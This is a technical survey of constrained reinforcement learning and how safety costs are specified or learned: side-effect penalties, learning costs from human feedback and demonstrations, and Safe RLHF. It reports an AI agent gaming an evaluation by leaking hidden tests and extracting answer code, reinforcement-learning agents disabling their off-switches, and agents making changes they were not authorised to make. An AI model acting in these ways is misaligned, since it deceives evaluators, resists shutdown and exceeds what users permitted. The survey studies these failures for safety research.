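Language-model agents now exploit scoring rules often enough to disrupt measurements of their abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

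The result depends on how the evaluators treat these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

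METR's standard practice resembles a 0/1 cost with a budget of zero, and it relies on detection in the same way. An exploit that the evaluators miss counts as a success and raises the 11.3-hour figure. METR applied the rule after the fact, so its results don't show how a model would behave if trained under it. Still, they show that a capable agent can find gaps in a scoring system even after its designers have tried to close them, and that how evaluators score those exploits can change the headline number more than twentyfold.

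Training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning adds pressure on the model to hide its intentions, so METR views OpenAI's decision not to do this favourably. METR also writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

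## Harms the cost function leaves out

An agent games a cost function by exploiting a term that measures some harm badly. Many harms have no term at all, so an agent can cause them without exploiting anything and stay within its cost budget.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. Designers who think of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one part of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. The designers want something closer to the task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A CMDP can include such constraints, but someone still has to specify them.

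### The 2016 problem list

Side effects are one of five problems in that paper, and a constrained formulation helps with them unequally.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What a CMDP adds |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores parts of the environment | A limit on the side effects that have a cost term |
| Reward hacking | The agent scores well in a way nobody intended | A limit on the exploits that the cost describes |
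| Scalable oversight | Judging behaviour properly is too expensive to do often | Nothing, because it assumes a cost at every step |
| Safe exploration | The agent does damage while it learns | A limit on that damage, if the algorithm respects it during training |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Nothing, because its guarantees assume the same transitions |

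Amodei and colleagues place safe exploration among the problems that can arise even when the designers have specified the correct objective, whereas side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong one. They note that engineers often handle exploration by hard-coding rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Designers need the same knowledge to write a cost function.

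Teaching material can hide this difference. The *Safe Reinforcement Learning* page in the documentation for DI-engine, a software library, lists all five problems as reasons to consider safety, then presents the CMDP with a given cost and describes algorithms. A student could easily conclude that the CMDP addresses all five.

### Side effects that nobody listed

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test worlds in which an omission like this can be measured. In each world, the agent receives a reward, but a performance function it never sees scores how well it does what the designers want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification when the two functions differ, and as one of robustness when they are the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

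In the side-effects world, a box blocks the direct way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 and each step subtracts 1. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can still push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, lists a reward of 45 and a performance of 35 for the short route, and 43 for both on the longer route.

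If the designers of a CMDP for this world didn't think about the box, the cost is 0 everywhere, and even a budget of 0 allows both routes. The best feasible policy takes the short route, because its return is 45 rather than 43, and the multiplier stays at zero. The constraint holds in every episode while the true cost is 10, and a better optimiser would only learn to push the box into the corner sooner.

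Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the box world. Both learned to earn high reward and ignored whether anyone could move the box back, as Leike and colleagues expected, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling the problem. Another world in the same suite, an island surrounded by water that destroys the robot, gives the agent its distance from the water as a safety constraint. Both algorithms solved the task but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because they ignored the constraint. A safe reinforcement learning algorithm could use the constraint to improve on that result, but the box world has no such constraint.

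Leike and colleagues also observe that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because doing so earns more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Similarly, it has no incentive to add a missing cost term.

### Harms that people know about but don't record

Sometimes the designers, or people they could ask, know about a harm, but the cost signal leaves it out. The harm may appear too late, be spread too thinly, or fall on people who aren't in the simulator.

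Suppose the hospital robot makes 100 trips a day between an isolation ward and the other wards, and on one trip in 2,000 it carries an infection that makes a patient ill two days later. The robot then causes an average of about 18 infections a year, even though its collision cost can be zero the whole time. A training episode of 1,000 one-second steps lasts less than 17 minutes, so each illness begins after the episode in which the robot spread the infection has ended.

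Longer episodes don't fix this, because a discount factor of 0.99 gives a cost that arrives when symptoms appear, 172,800 steps after the trip, a weight of about $10^{-754}$. The designers have to assign the cost when the robot causes the harm. They could add $1/2000$ each time it leaves the isolation ward without disinfecting its wheels, but that number has to come from hospital records because the simulator does not model microbes.

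Diffuse harms are harder to notice. If each trip holds up four people for 30 seconds at a lift, 100 trips a day take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of other people's time, though no single delay is worth reporting. A simulator that models only one floor leaves out the people waiting on the others.

### Harms that depend on history

A cost function $c(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step and adds the numbers up, but total harm is not always the sum of per-step costs. In the master's thesis *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, Srivastava (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles. Its user may tolerate splashing pedestrians occasionally but not frequently, and the car's state doesn't record how often it has splashed people.

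Suppose a road has four puddles, each of which takes one step to cross at any speed. Up to two splashes per trip do no harm, and three or more do one unit of harm. Let a per-step cost function assign cost $x_i$ to a splash at puddle $i$. One splash is harmless wherever it happens, so every $x_i$ must be 0. Four splashes then have a total cost of 0, although they do one unit of harm.

The designers might settle for counting splashes, with a budget of two per trip on average. Three cars could all use that budget exactly:

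| Car's behaviour | Average splashes per trip | Share of trips with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Splashes at the first two puddles only | 2 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin at each puddle | 2 | 31% |
| Tosses one coin before the trip, then splashes at all four puddles or none | 2 | 50% |

The two cars that toss coins also have the same occupancy measure, since each splashes at any given puddle on half of its trips. Any cost summed over steps therefore gives them the same total, although one does 1.6 times as much harm as the other.

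If the designers know that the number of splashes matters, they can add a counter to the state and assign a cost of 1 to the third splash. The harm is then an ordinary per-step cost. But it is hard to know which part of the past to count, and Srivastava warns that the extra state may make planning the main task intractable.

### Penalising change itself

The main alternative to listing more side effects is a general penalty on changing the world, which could also cover those nobody listed. Amodei and colleagues call this an impact regulariser and also mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Both require a definition of how much the agent has changed the world.

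Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it by what the agent could still bring about. They write the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The relative reachability penalty compares the present state $x$ with a baseline state $b$, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In a world with $n$ states, it is

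$$D(x,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\bigl\{0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\bigr\}.$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than a push that lets the agent move the box back. A simpler penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, doesn't distinguish the two pushes. After either one, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact baseline state, so both get the maximum penalty of 1.

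Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachability with the ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the discounted total the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) trains the agent on

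$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the hospital robot has a vase in front of it and two auxiliary goals, to be at its charging dock and to have the vase intact on its stand. The values are made up:

| Action | $Q$ for the dock | $Q$ for the vase | Total change from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 10 | 0 |
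| Drive through the vase | 8.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Go round it | 7.8 | 9.9 | 0.3 |

The scale is $8 + 10 = 18$, so the scaled penalties are about 0.583 for driving through and 0.017 for going round. If this step's reward is 0.2 for driving through and 0 for going round, then at the paper's default $\lambda = 0.67$ the robot gets $0.2 - 0.391 = -0.191$ for driving through and $-0.011$ for going round. It goes round because that total is higher, and it would do the same for any $\lambda$ above about 0.35.

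The example works because one goal involves the vase. If both goals were places on the floor, breaking the vase would hardly change either value. Turner and colleagues draw their auxiliary goals at random, giving every state an arbitrary value. In a small world, almost any such goal assigns different values to states where the vase is whole and states where it is broken. They use 30 random goals by default, but five were enough in a test on the box world. They take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve others, including the one the designers forgot to specify.

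Either measure can become the cost in a CMDP. For AUP it is

$$c_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}, \qquad J_{c_{\text{AUP}}}(\pi) \le d.$$

Then $R_{\text{AUP}}$ is the usual penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, where the designers fix the weight $\lambda$ in advance. If they set a cost budget instead, the algorithm finds $\lambda$.

A budget for impact can also fail, because harmless steps and broken vases count toward the same total. If a careful trip takes 100 steps at about 0.017 each, the budget has to be at least 1.67, without discounting. That budget also allows a 32-step route that breaks two vases, since $2 \times 0.583 + 30 \times 0.017 \approx 1.67$.

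Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint for a different reason. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, whatever the reward, because it can't unbreak the eggs. With a penalty, the agent will break the eggs if the reward is large enough, but it won't break the vase to take a slightly shorter route. A constraint with a positive budget would also let the agent break some eggs, but the designers would need to set a new budget for each recipe.

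### Results, from gridworlds to SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in four small worlds, scaling the hidden performance so that the desired behaviour scores 1 and the unsafe behaviour scores 0. In the box world, agents with no penalty or the simpler penalty scored 0, while agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight on each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden performance. Their results therefore show that a good weight exists, but designers who can't measure hidden performance would have to find it some other way.

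*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns do not affect the reward, but many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

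Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the green cells after an episode with those in a copy of the world where the agent did nothing. They run both worlds for another 1,000 steps and compare the averages, so damage that develops after the agent has finished also counts. This would include a delayed harm like the hospital infection, if the simulator modelled it. They insist that researchers use the score only for testing. Training with a penalty on disturbing green cells would make the benchmark trivial, because the agent is supposed to avoid side effects in general without knowing which ones the test counts. Their baseline agents did the tasks well but caused large side effects.

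Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal because random goals are too hard to learn in worlds with billions of states. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the goal's reward. The baseline was PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

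| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near cells that spawn life at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A goal unrelated to the task reduced side effects on all four tasks, which is impressive. The reduction varied a lot, though, and these agents were tested on the worlds they had trained in. In a separate test on the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, but AUP still did better than PPO even at its worst setting.

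A cruder penalty, on every cell that differs from its starting value, prevented side effects better than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but its agent earned less reward. Without spawners, green cells rarely change unless the agent disturbs them, so this penalty comes close to measuring the hidden score directly. With spawners, the agent trained with this penalty usually wandered and earned no reward. AUP also works only within a narrow range of penalty weights. At five times the default weight, the AUP agent became more cautious, and beyond that it stopped moving.

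### Objections to penalising change

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and each obvious choice rewards some odd behaviour.

| Baseline | Odd behaviour | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent stops other people from changing things | It took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break |
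| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent may ignore harms that inaction would also cause | It avoided both of the behaviours above |

Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that skips only the latest action, and it is the standard answer to the first two problems. It penalizes each change once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. On its own, it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized. Both groups therefore simulate doing nothing for several more steps, from the state after the action and from the state where the agent skipped it, and compare the outcomes.

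The fix needs a good model of the world. In Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds, an AUP agent with a perfect model and this forward simulation passed every test. A model-free version failed the test where the agent could disable its off-switch, and an ordinary agent without a penalty failed three.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if the agent does nothing, so a penalty measured against inaction would ignore coffee spilled inside the car. Wainwright and Eckersley add that an agent with this penalty might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive choice. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

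Another objection is that these penalties count harmless and welcome changes. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided, and that the real concern is harm to other people's interests. They reply that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. This is plausible in a tidy ward but less so where the present state is bad, for example if boxes block a fire exit and a penalised robot leaves them there. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback, but the measure then depends again on what people thought to mention.

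Turner and colleagues designed AUP to penalise gains in ability as well as losses, so that the agent will accept being switched off. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that doesn't, so penalising only losses wouldn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. In their tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with relative reachability, but warn that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making useful changes.

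The more basic limitation is that impact penalties address only side effects nobody listed. If the simulator contains no microbes, disinfecting the wheels changes none of the auxiliary values, so the penalty is the same either way. $c_{\text{AUP}}$ also still depends only on the present state and action, so the two cars that toss coins would receive the same total penalty.

### Learning how severe a history is

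Srivastava's method, Controller-Assisted Safe Planning (CASP), deals with harms that depend on history. An oracle, typically a person, first rates whole trajectories by the severity of their side effects, for example as none, mild or severe.

It then learns a finite state controller from these ratings. The controller has a fixed number of internal nodes and moves between them as it reads a trajectory and predicts the rating. For the puddles, four nodes would be enough, one each for zero, one, two, and three or more splashes. Nobody has to program the method to count splashes, because it searches for whatever memory best predicts the ratings.

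Finally, CASP solves a CMDP over pairs of a state and a controller node. The node records the relevant history, so side effects can again be assessed step by step, using a linear programme like the one for an ordinary CMDP. For example, 500 map positions and four nodes give 2,000 pairs. The constraints limit how often each kind of side effect occurs, with limits of, for example, 0.1 for severe ones and 0.2 for mild ones. Another constraint, the slack, limits how much of the best achievable task performance the agent may give up, and was 15% in some tests.

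Srivastava tested CASP on navigation and on a task where pushing a box over a rug dirties the rug, and reports that it outperformed the previous best method with limited data. In simple rug examples, where a per-step cost can express the harm, CASP caused no side effects. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) uses neural networks to handle the same kind of problem in large and continuous state spaces, though Srivastava considers a controller easier to explain than a network.

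Both methods need someone to see the harm and rate it. A rater could teach the car about splashes by watching its trips, but couldn't teach the hospital robot about infections that way, because the trips that cause infections look like the trips that don't.

### Side effects of language-model agents

The agents in these experiments learned about boxes and vases only from their training signals. Language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, have also learned from text what people usually object to, so they might avoid many side effects that no cost function covers.

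*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks in which an agent could change things it had no permission to change. Agents made such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved what the user had asked for. A measure of success alone would miss the damage in those successful runs. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with a trap built into them. The tasks were designed to provoke such errors, so these aren't rates for ordinary office work.

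The benchmark also checks whether the agent's side effects stayed within what the user had authorised, whereas AUP and relative reachability measure how much the agent changed. This answers the omelette objection, because an irreversible change the user asked for counts as part of the task. Designers could use this check as a cost, with 1 for each unauthorised change. But an authorised change can also do harm, as when a user asks the agent to message 5,000 customers and the message contains a mistake.

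*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also applies reversibility to tool-using agents, with a guard called POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A strict guard would block some actions the user wants, since sending an email is hard to reverse and often what the user asked for. The paper also notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets whoever provides a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, but treats the marks as advisory. A cost function based on these marks would assign zero cost to a destructive tool wrongly marked read-only. The paper also reports that on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of its trained agents learned to ask.

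*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) updates AUP by replacing the auxiliary $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting $\lambda$ while the system is running. This removes the need to guess the weight in advance and gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But the guarantee can cover only outcomes that somebody detects and labels, so it would not cover an infection that nobody traces back to the robot.

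## Learning the cost function from people

People often recognise unsafe behaviour that they could not have defined in advance. Designers who can't write a cost function may therefore be able to learn one from people's judgements or behaviour. The learned cost, $\hat c$, then replaces the given cost in the constraint. Nobody has to write the correct function by hand, but each method makes some other assumption instead, usually about what people notice and how consistently they act on it.

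### Labels on trajectories

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn the cost from yes-or-no labels. An evaluator watches a recording of the agent, segment by segment, and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was. The designers know the reward and the budget beforehand, and they assume that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe, so the cost is always 0 or 1.

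If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is safe, the probability of a "safe" label for a segment is the product of $p$ over its steps. Fitting this product directly doesn't work for long segments. Even if every step has $p = 0.99$, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on single steps. The best possible classifier is then

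$$p(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a) + n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

where the two counts are how often the pair appeared in safe and in unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 wherever $p$ is below one half.

An unsafe pair never appears in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its learned cost is always 1. A safe pair can also get a cost of 1 if it appears mostly in unsafe segments. If the hospital robot crosses the lift lobby on every trip and hits something elsewhere on 70% of the labelled trips, the lobby counts as unsafe until that share falls below half. The learned cost can therefore only overstate the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one.

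The proof requires feedback on every state-action pair and correct labels. If evaluators label single steps and miss 40% of scrapes along the glass partition, most scrapes are still labeled "unsafe", so the learned cost of a scrape is 1. If they miss 60%, the learned cost is 0, even for scrapes like the ones they caught.

The behaviour that a known budget allows also depends on the evaluator, who decides which steps are unsafe. A budget of 40 unsafe steps per episode is much stricter if the evaluator marks every step within a metre of a patient than if they mark only contact.

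The table compares RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method, with an ordinary Lagrangian method that was given the true cost. The RLSF figures are averages over six runs, while the Lagrangian figures come from the best run.

| Task | Reward: RLSF | Reward: true cost known | True violations: RLSF | True violations: true cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps | 0.4% of steps |
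| Half Cheetah | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% of steps | 0.42% of steps |
| Point Goal (budget 40) | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| Car Goal (budget 40) | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |

These are good results, but a script rather than a person produced the labels from the simulator's true cost, so the evaluator never missed an accident. In the Goal, Push and driving tasks, which were the hardest, the script labelled every step, so the learner received $c^*$ itself on every recording that the evaluator saw. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step because contact with small obstacles is brief, and because an untrained driving agent is so unsafe that every longer segment would get the same label. They acknowledge that real feedback is noisier and that the method still needs a test with people.

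### Comparisons between trajectories

Li and colleagues learn the budget as well as the cost. Raters compare pairs of trajectories and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. The method assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the total learned cost of trajectory $\tau$, then

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\bigl(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

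A safety label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the safety limit, whose learned cost is 0. The probability that a trajectory $\tau$ is labeled "safe" is therefore $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$, and the constraint becomes $J_{\hat c}(\pi) \le 0$. The labels set the zero point of the learned cost, so the constraint needs no separate budget.

As noted earlier, a perfect ranking can still give the wrong total, and that can happen here. Suppose a policy makes ten trips, nine with a true cost of 10 and one with a true cost of 130, under a budget of 20. The average is 22, so the policy is unsafe. A model that assigns $-2$ to the good trips and $+4$ to the bad one ranks and classifies all ten correctly, but its average is $-1.4$, which meets the constraint. Training does little to raise the 4, because the model already predicts the "unsafe" label with 98% confidence.

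Li and colleagues address this with a dead zone, a margin $\delta$ by which the cost of unsafe trajectories should exceed zero. In the example, a margin of 1 makes the unsafe label push the cost up about 2.6 times as strongly. During training, the method adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share that raters report.

This adjustment helps when the model underestimates how bad unsafe trajectories tend to be, but it can't recover information missing from the labels. If the bad trip had cost 30 instead of 130, the average would be 12 and the policy would be safe, but careful raters would give the same rankings and labels. The predicted and reported shares of unsafe trips are both 10% in either case, so the adjustment changes nothing. In effect, the method assumes that the tail it builds into the cost is about as heavy as the real one.

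In Li and colleagues' robot tests, the learned cost function came close enough. The table gives average reward and true cost for two navigation tasks over five runs.

| Method | Goal: reward | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Button: reward | Button: true cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Comparisons with a dead zone | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
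| Comparisons without one | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

Without the dead zone, the agent went 35% over the true limit in Goal and 27% over in Button. Li and colleagues conclude from the training curves that it still satisfied its learned constraint. This is direct experimental evidence that a policy can meet a learned constraint while breaking the true one.

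RLSF did far worse here than when Chirra and colleagues, who created it, tested it on a similar Goal task. Li and colleagues blame segment labels, which tend to overstate cost. That is plausible, since Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps in their task, but the limits also differed, at 40 in their test and 20 in this one. The result probably reflects how finely evaluators label more than how well RLSF works in general.

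The dead zone has to be the right size. With $\delta = 2$ the agent became too cautious, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the gain was small. Li and colleagues also assume that the feedback is noiseless and consistent, which is a strong assumption for judgements they describe as subjective.

### Demonstrations

A third source of evidence is what careful people do. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this idea with two bridges. The simulator gives more reward for the lower bridge because it is shorter, but in the real world a lion sits on it, so the expert takes the upper one. An agent that knows the reward can see that the expert gave some up and infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

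The method extends Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Both look for the set of forbidden state-action pairs that makes the demonstrations most likely. They assume that the demonstrator chooses among the permitted trajectories with probability

$$\Pr(\tau \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ permitted by } \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\tau')}},$$

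where $\mathcal{C}$ is the forbidden set and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator prefers higher rewards.

In the hospital example, the rewards are 10 for the corridor, 9 for the day room and 4 for the tunnel, and a new detour through the chapel has a reward of 1. Porters push the parcels by hand on 20 trips and always use the tunnel. With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, the probability of choosing the tunnel is 0.2% per trip. Forbidding the corridor raises it to 0.7%, and forbidding the day room too raises it to 95%. The algorithm therefore correctly infers that the porters avoid both.

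Forbidding the chapel as well raises the probability to 100%, although nobody has reason to think the chapel is dangerous. Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, which would probably leave the chapel out. They represent the constraints with a neural network. Their method trains a policy under the current constraints, compares its behaviour with the demonstrations, and raises the cost of behaviour that the demonstrations don't contain.

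**Why the reward must be known.** Porters who always use the tunnel may be protecting patients, or they may prefer it because the corridor doors are hard to open with a trolley. A constraint on the corridor and a lower reward for it would explain their trips equally well. Demonstrations can only show how attractive a route is overall, so the algorithm needs the reward to work out how much of the avoidance is due to a constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states the assumption that the reward is known. If the assumed reward is wrong, the error ends up in the learned cost.

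Different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Forbidding the corridor and the day room explains the porters' trips, but so does forbidding everything except the tunnel. Both sets give the same best policy for the present reward, so twenty more trips to the old wards would not show which is right. They lead to different behavior when the job changes. If a new ward opens behind the chapel, the first set lets the robot drive through a funeral, while the second stops it from delivering there at all.

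Anwar and colleagues tested their method on a small track where the agent earns 3 for each golden tile it steps onto. Without constraints, an agent steps back and forth on one tile instead of going round the track. They also tested two simulated robots that must not move too far backwards. In these tests, agents trained with the learned constraints matched the demonstrator's reward and avoided the violations. When the constraints learned on one robot were transferred to two others, only their method performed as well as an agent given the true constraints. Two simpler methods had no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored constraints, because they forbade too much. This work covers only constraints with a budget of zero, and the formula for the demonstrator's choices holds only in worlds without chance events.

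Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, learn the constraints without needing the demonstrator's reward. Their method draws boxes around the demonstrated behaviour, in terms of features such as speed and distance to obstacles, and gives a cost of 1 to everything outside the boxes. This assumes that whatever the experts never did is forbidden. Since that is too strict, the method drops any rule that the agent rarely breaks during training. But how often the agent breaks a rule depends on its reward, so the choice of which rules to keep does too, and the chapel rule would be among the first dropped.

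(Baert and colleagues also write that a union of convex boxes is convex. This is false, since two boxes can form an L, but the method doesn't depend on it because the cost applies to each step separately.)

Their results show how much learned constraints depend on the task people demonstrate. In both Safety Gym tasks, Goal and Push, the robot has to avoid hazards. Constraints learned from Goal demonstrations gave the Goal robot a reward of 13.9 and a true cost of 27.9. The same constraints gave the Push robot a true cost of 54.5, compared with 26.2 for constraints learned from Push demonstrations. Constraints learned from Push demonstrations cut the Goal robot's true cost to 4.5 but also cut its reward to 0.5.

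An advantage of the boxes is that people can read the rules. Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of human drivers on German motorways, and these rules reduced collisions compared with two agents trained without them. One rule pushes the car into a lane further left when certain gaps in traffic are large, which Baert and colleagues call debatable. Another sets a minimum speed of 20.67, presumably in metres per second (about 74 km/h), so a car that stops for an accident would break it. An engineer can spot and delete such a rule, which is much harder when the cost is a neural network.

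### Costs written by a language model

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, ask a language model to write the cost function as code. They want the cost function that produces the highest-scoring policy after training. For an ordinary constraint, a policy's score would be its reward if it stays within the cost budget and a large negative number otherwise.

The language model receives a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost functions, and writes several candidates. The designers add some rough ones. A filter removes code that doesn't run, and a person rejects candidates that plainly contradict the requirement. The system trains an agent briefly on each candidate, sums the candidates weighted by their scores, and gives the result back to the language model for the next round. It adds the cost to the reward as a penalty, so there is no multiplier.

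Wang and colleagues tested this in three runs on one navigation task with hazards in fixed places. An agent trained on the reward alone finished every episode but averaged 0.22 hazard exposures per episode. The best version of E2CFD finished every episode with no exposures and took 1.6 times as long to train. Versions that scored the candidates earlier, or with a different scoring function, averaged between 0.013 and 0.039 exposures per episode, and one of them finished only 87% of episodes.

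The language model also wrote those scoring functions, so a harm missing from the prompt may be missing from both the cost and the score. Wang and colleagues keep the manual review because, they say, incomplete prompts often lead the model to overlook requirements. In the experiment, the model started from a cost function that already covered the hazards. The results show that it can turn a correct cost into one that is easier to train on. Leaving a harm out of the prompt would be a fairer test of whether the model can find a missing one.

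### Safe RLHF

The best-known learned cost for language models comes from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Raters judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The designers train a reward model $r$ on the first set of judgements and a cost model $\hat c$ on the second, and then solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat c(x,y)\bigr] \le d,$$

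where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the reply. This is a CMDP with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. A Lagrange multiplier combines the two scores, and a further penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explicitly assumes that a true but unknown cost $c^*(x,y)$ exists and that raters' comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model for that cost. Ideally, every possible reply would have a cost below 0, but this is hard to enforce, so the constraint applies to the average cost. A single $c^*$ is doubtful when groups of readers disagree, as they did about offensive replies.

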